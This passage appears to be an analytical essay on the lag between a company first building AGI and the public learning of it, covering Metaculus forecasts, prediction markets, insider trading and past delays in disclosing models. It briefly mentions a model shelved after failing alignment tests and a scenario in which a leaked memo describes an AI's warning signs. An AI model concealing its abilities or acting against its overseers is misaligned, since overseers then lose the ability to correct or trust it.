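Metaculus question 7252 is the closest thing to a public forecast of the disclosure gap. In autumn 2024 its median was about 50 days and its upper quartile was 222 days, which gives a rough idea of how late the dates recorded for AGI could be.

### How late the dates would be

Taking 50 days from the median for question 5121, 8 November 2030, gives 19 September 2030. Taking 222 days gives 31 March 2030.

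These dates are approximate, because subtracting one median from another doesn't give an exact median. The median gap is 50 days whether the longest gaps last one year or ten, but their length still affects when AGI probably first existed. If the disclosure date is uncertain by years and unrelated to the gap, the median date when AGI first existed is earlier than the median disclosure date by roughly the average gap. That average is at least 103 days, using the shortest gap that fits each part of the forecast: zero days for the lowest quarter, 9 for the next, 50 for the third, 222 for the next 8.2%, and 417 (10,000 hours) for the top 16.8%. An average of 103 days would put the median date when AGI first existed at 28 July 2030.

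Even a correction of 222 days is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast for question 5121. The forecast's quartiles are more than eight years apart, and its median moved by about two and a half years between February and October 2026. Someone who wants to know in which decade AGI will arrive can ignore the correction.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, makes a similar correction explicitly. It predicts when the leading company will "internally develop" a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Because its data come from public models, it subtracts about 1.2 months for the delay before release, with an 80% range from a quarter of a month to six months. This correction is also small compared with the range of Lifland's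 April 2025 forecast for the coder, which had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

Their gap is the time by which internal systems lead public releases. It is longer than the disclosure gap if companies describe systems before releasing them. They apply it only to superhuman coders. Applying a correction to question 5121 is an inference from that question's rules.

### Why a few months could matter

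A few months can matter much more to someone who has to respond to AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow during each gap if that pace continued, though it may not hold in 2030.

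| Disclosure gap | Adjusted median for question 5121 | Growth in time horizon during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 19 September 2030 | 1.4 times |
| 103 days | 28 July 2030 | 1.9 times |
| 222 days | 31 March 2030 | 4.1 times (about two doublings) |

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that working inside an AI company is currently about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He expects competition to shrink this advantage at first. It could then grow if one company's AIs sped up its research enough to give it a secure lead, because the company would have less reason to release anything, and outsiders would be furthest behind when progress was fastest.

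The company would also be using its system during those months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use shapes which systems the public later gets, and when. Before the public heard about an AGI, the company might already have used it to help build its successor.

### What silence tells an observer

People can also misread a forecast that is accurate under its rules. The simplest mistake is to treat a forecasting question that hasn't resolved yet as proof that AGI doesn't exist.

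Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that the public would have heard about it by now if it did. Out of 1,000 such situations, AGI exists in 100, and the public has heard about it in 50 of those. The public has heard nothing in the other 950 situations, and AGI exists in 50 of them. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%.

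Public silence is stronger evidence against a hidden AGI when disclosure was more likely. If there was a 90% chance that the public would have heard about an AGI, silence lowers a 10% estimate that one exists to about 1%. If the chance was 20%, the estimate falls only to about 8%. A company is more likely to have disclosed an old system than a new one, so silence is decent evidence that nobody had AGI two years ago but almost no evidence that nobody had it last week.

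This calculation follows from the rules and isn't taken from a particular forecaster. Forecasters have raised the possibility of hidden AGI, though often lightly. RemNi, who created the Manifold market *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, commented there "AGI achieved internally?" and then said it was a joke.

A second mistake is to treat the chance of an announcement as the chance of AGI. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and suggested that such bets may hold clues to when AGI will arrive. The article described the bets correctly, but a reader could easily forget that the figure refers to an announcement.

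### Questions that depend on the date of AGI

Metaculus users also forecast what will happen after AGI, and an error in the date of AGI carries over to those forecasts. Their median for the time from a weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months. The question's title refers to when the weak AGI "is created", but somebody has to decide when that was, and the answer to question 3479 would be an obvious date to use.

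Suppose the imagined company's system is the first weak AGI, and superintelligence follows 28.1 months after 1 October 2028. The wait would appear to be 24 months if counted from the paper of 1 February 2029. With the same delay, a true wait of 8.45 months would appear to be about 4.4 months. If the company also hid the superintelligence for four months, the two errors would cancel out.

Another series of questions is about the world five years after AGI. The median forecast is that 39.7% of the US population will be employed, though only 28 people have answered. If a company disclosed its AGI four months late, employment would be measured five years and four months after the system first worked, giving AI more time to displace workers. In both cases, a late starting date makes the effects of AGI look faster than they were.

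Secrecy could also give the credit to the wrong developer. On who will develop the first AGI, Metaculus has shown Alphabet at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%. If one company developed AGI in secret and a rival then announced its own, the rival would probably get the credit unless the first company could later prove that it got there earlier.

### How long companies have kept models to themselves

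The record of real models is easier to interpret if we separate late release from late disclosure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that OpenAI released the weights of its largest GPT-2 model, the numbers that make up the trained model, 264 days after the announcement. That is longer than the 222-day gap above, but the public knew about the system throughout. The wait for the weights wouldn't matter under Metaculus's date rule.

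According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months. Rumours about o1's forerunner, Q*, did get out. On the Manifold market *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, one trader commented only "Q*", but the public can learn very little about what a system can do from its name.

Companies disclosed several unreleased models in 2026, some of them quickly:

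- In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the problems had never appeared online and the challenge lasted one week, so the lag between the attempts and their disclosure was probably a matter of weeks at most.
- Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after starting to use it internally, at a time when it had no plans to release it, Buck writes.
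- On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 33 days later. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported mathematical results from the newly released model, so a reader who first heard of them there might have dated the ability about a month late.
- On 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in computer science. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* before the end of the month, so the lag was at most 15 days.

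In two other cases, the dates don't allow a measurement. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The posting date doesn't show when the model first became capable of the work. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. The public learned that the model existed, but a market that requires customer access would never count it.

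The short lags are somewhat reassuring, but they come from a biased sample. Companies had good reason to publicise mathematical breakthroughs, and a system that a company is still hiding can't appear in the list. The lags for the mathematics also start when a model produced a result, and the model may have been capable of producing it well before then.

Even the developer can fail to notice a model's ability. In August 2026 Anthropic described a new lower bound that an unreleased research version of Claude had found while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The model first tried 650 ideas without success. An employee who wasn't a mathematician told it to try again, and it succeeded after coordinating about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. If he had given up after the first attempt, Anthropic might not have known that its model could do this.

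Future gaps may be longer. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public deployment. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models trained from a stronger one that they never released. A company might also keep its best models internal for safety. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers doing this to give people defending against misuse a head start, but warns that it would be costly and that a later jump in publicly available abilities could make matters worse. A company that withheld its models could still publish what they can do.

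### Leaks and insider trading

Secrets also get out. The interviewed researchers named leaks, commercial pressure and a culture of boasting as things that work against secrecy. In *AI 2027*, as Lifland retells it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the leading company works with the government because it doesn't want officials to find out later that it hid something. An employee then quits and leaks a memo about the AI's warning signs to the *New York Times*. The scenario is only a guess at plausible behaviour, and the company has already been using the system when the leak happens.

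Prediction markets could speed up leaks by rewarding insiders for trading on what they know. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* makes this case and suggests subsidising important markets. It also warns that companies may behave worse if they expect leaks, and that a market needs enough money in it to work.

Something like this happened on Manifold in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A user who knew about it opened markets on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders without inside knowledge pushed the May price down to 10%, while people who had seen the statement bought YES. The Center asked the market's creator to delete the market, but Manifold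 had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets.

Outsiders learned that something was coming, but the date remained unclear. Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply, and others flooded the comments with jokes. One leading trader was 95% sure someone had inside information and still bet against May. Shortly before the Center posted the statement on Twitter on 30 May, the price was only 59%.

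An AGI would probably be harder to detect this way. The statement had many signatories and was going to be public within days, whereas a company could restrict knowledge of an AGI to a small team for months. The insiders on Manifold were also playing for mana. Insiders could earn real money on Kalshi, but Kalshi looks for insider trading. In March 2026 the YouTube star MrBeast fired a video editor whom Kalshi had accused of insider trading after he made $4,000, according to Fortune's *Kalshi* news page.

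### Announcements without AGI

A company can also announce AGI too early, either for publicity or because it sincerely overestimates its system. The First Proof challenge provided a small example of sincere overestimation. eWeek reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said the internal model had probably solved six of the ten problems, then reduced the number to five.

False announcements can push the price of a market on whether AGI will be announced above the chance that AGI exists. Suppose that chance is 10%, a company with AGI would announce it half the time, and there is an 8% chance of an announcement if nobody has AGI. True announcements would contribute 5 percentage points to the price and false ones about 7, for a total of about 12%. An announcement would then be more likely to be false than true. Without false announcements, the price would be 5%, half the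 chance that AGI exists.

Prices in early 2025 suggest that traders expected loose claims of AGI. Traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. Manifold traders put the chance that anyone would create AGI and announce it at only 14%. A true announcement by OpenAI would have met both conditions, so if traders expected only true announcements, they should have given OpenAI the lower chance. But the difference could also arise because the traders on each site had different ideas of AGI.

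Companies have been more restrained about claiming AGI than those prices implied. Metaculus found that no major lab claimed AGI in 2025, and that OpenAI didn't call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release.

A premature announcement is less of a problem for the main Metaculus questions, because calling a system "AGI" isn't enough to meet their criteria. But the questions can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers. If the developers wrongly said that their system could pass every test, Metaculus might resolve the question too early and have to correct it later.

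### Untested systems and unread criteria

The tests may delay the resolution of these questions more than secrecy does. The medians for questions 3479 and 5121 are 1,162 days apart, more than five times the 222-day gap. The two questions differ in more than robotics, but the comparison shows how much the choice of tests can matter. A very capable system might also fail the Turing test by refusing to tell a judge how to make a chemical weapon.

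Even when no model is secret, a question can resolve late because nobody has run the test. If someone eventually tests a system and it passes, Metaculus can still record the date the system was first publicly described, so only the ruling is late. But the developer may have replaced the system by then. If only the successor is tested and passes, Metaculus will record the successor's date, which is later than the date the original system would have received.

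This assumes that forecasters follow the criteria. Some people who have discussed the Metaculus questions suspect that many users forecast their own idea of AGI, while others think that regular users pay close attention to the wording. The criteria are long, and users can enter a forecast without reading them. Anyone who ignored them and guessed when AGI would first exist has left out the disclosure gap, so subtracting 50 or 222 days from that person's forecast would make it too early.
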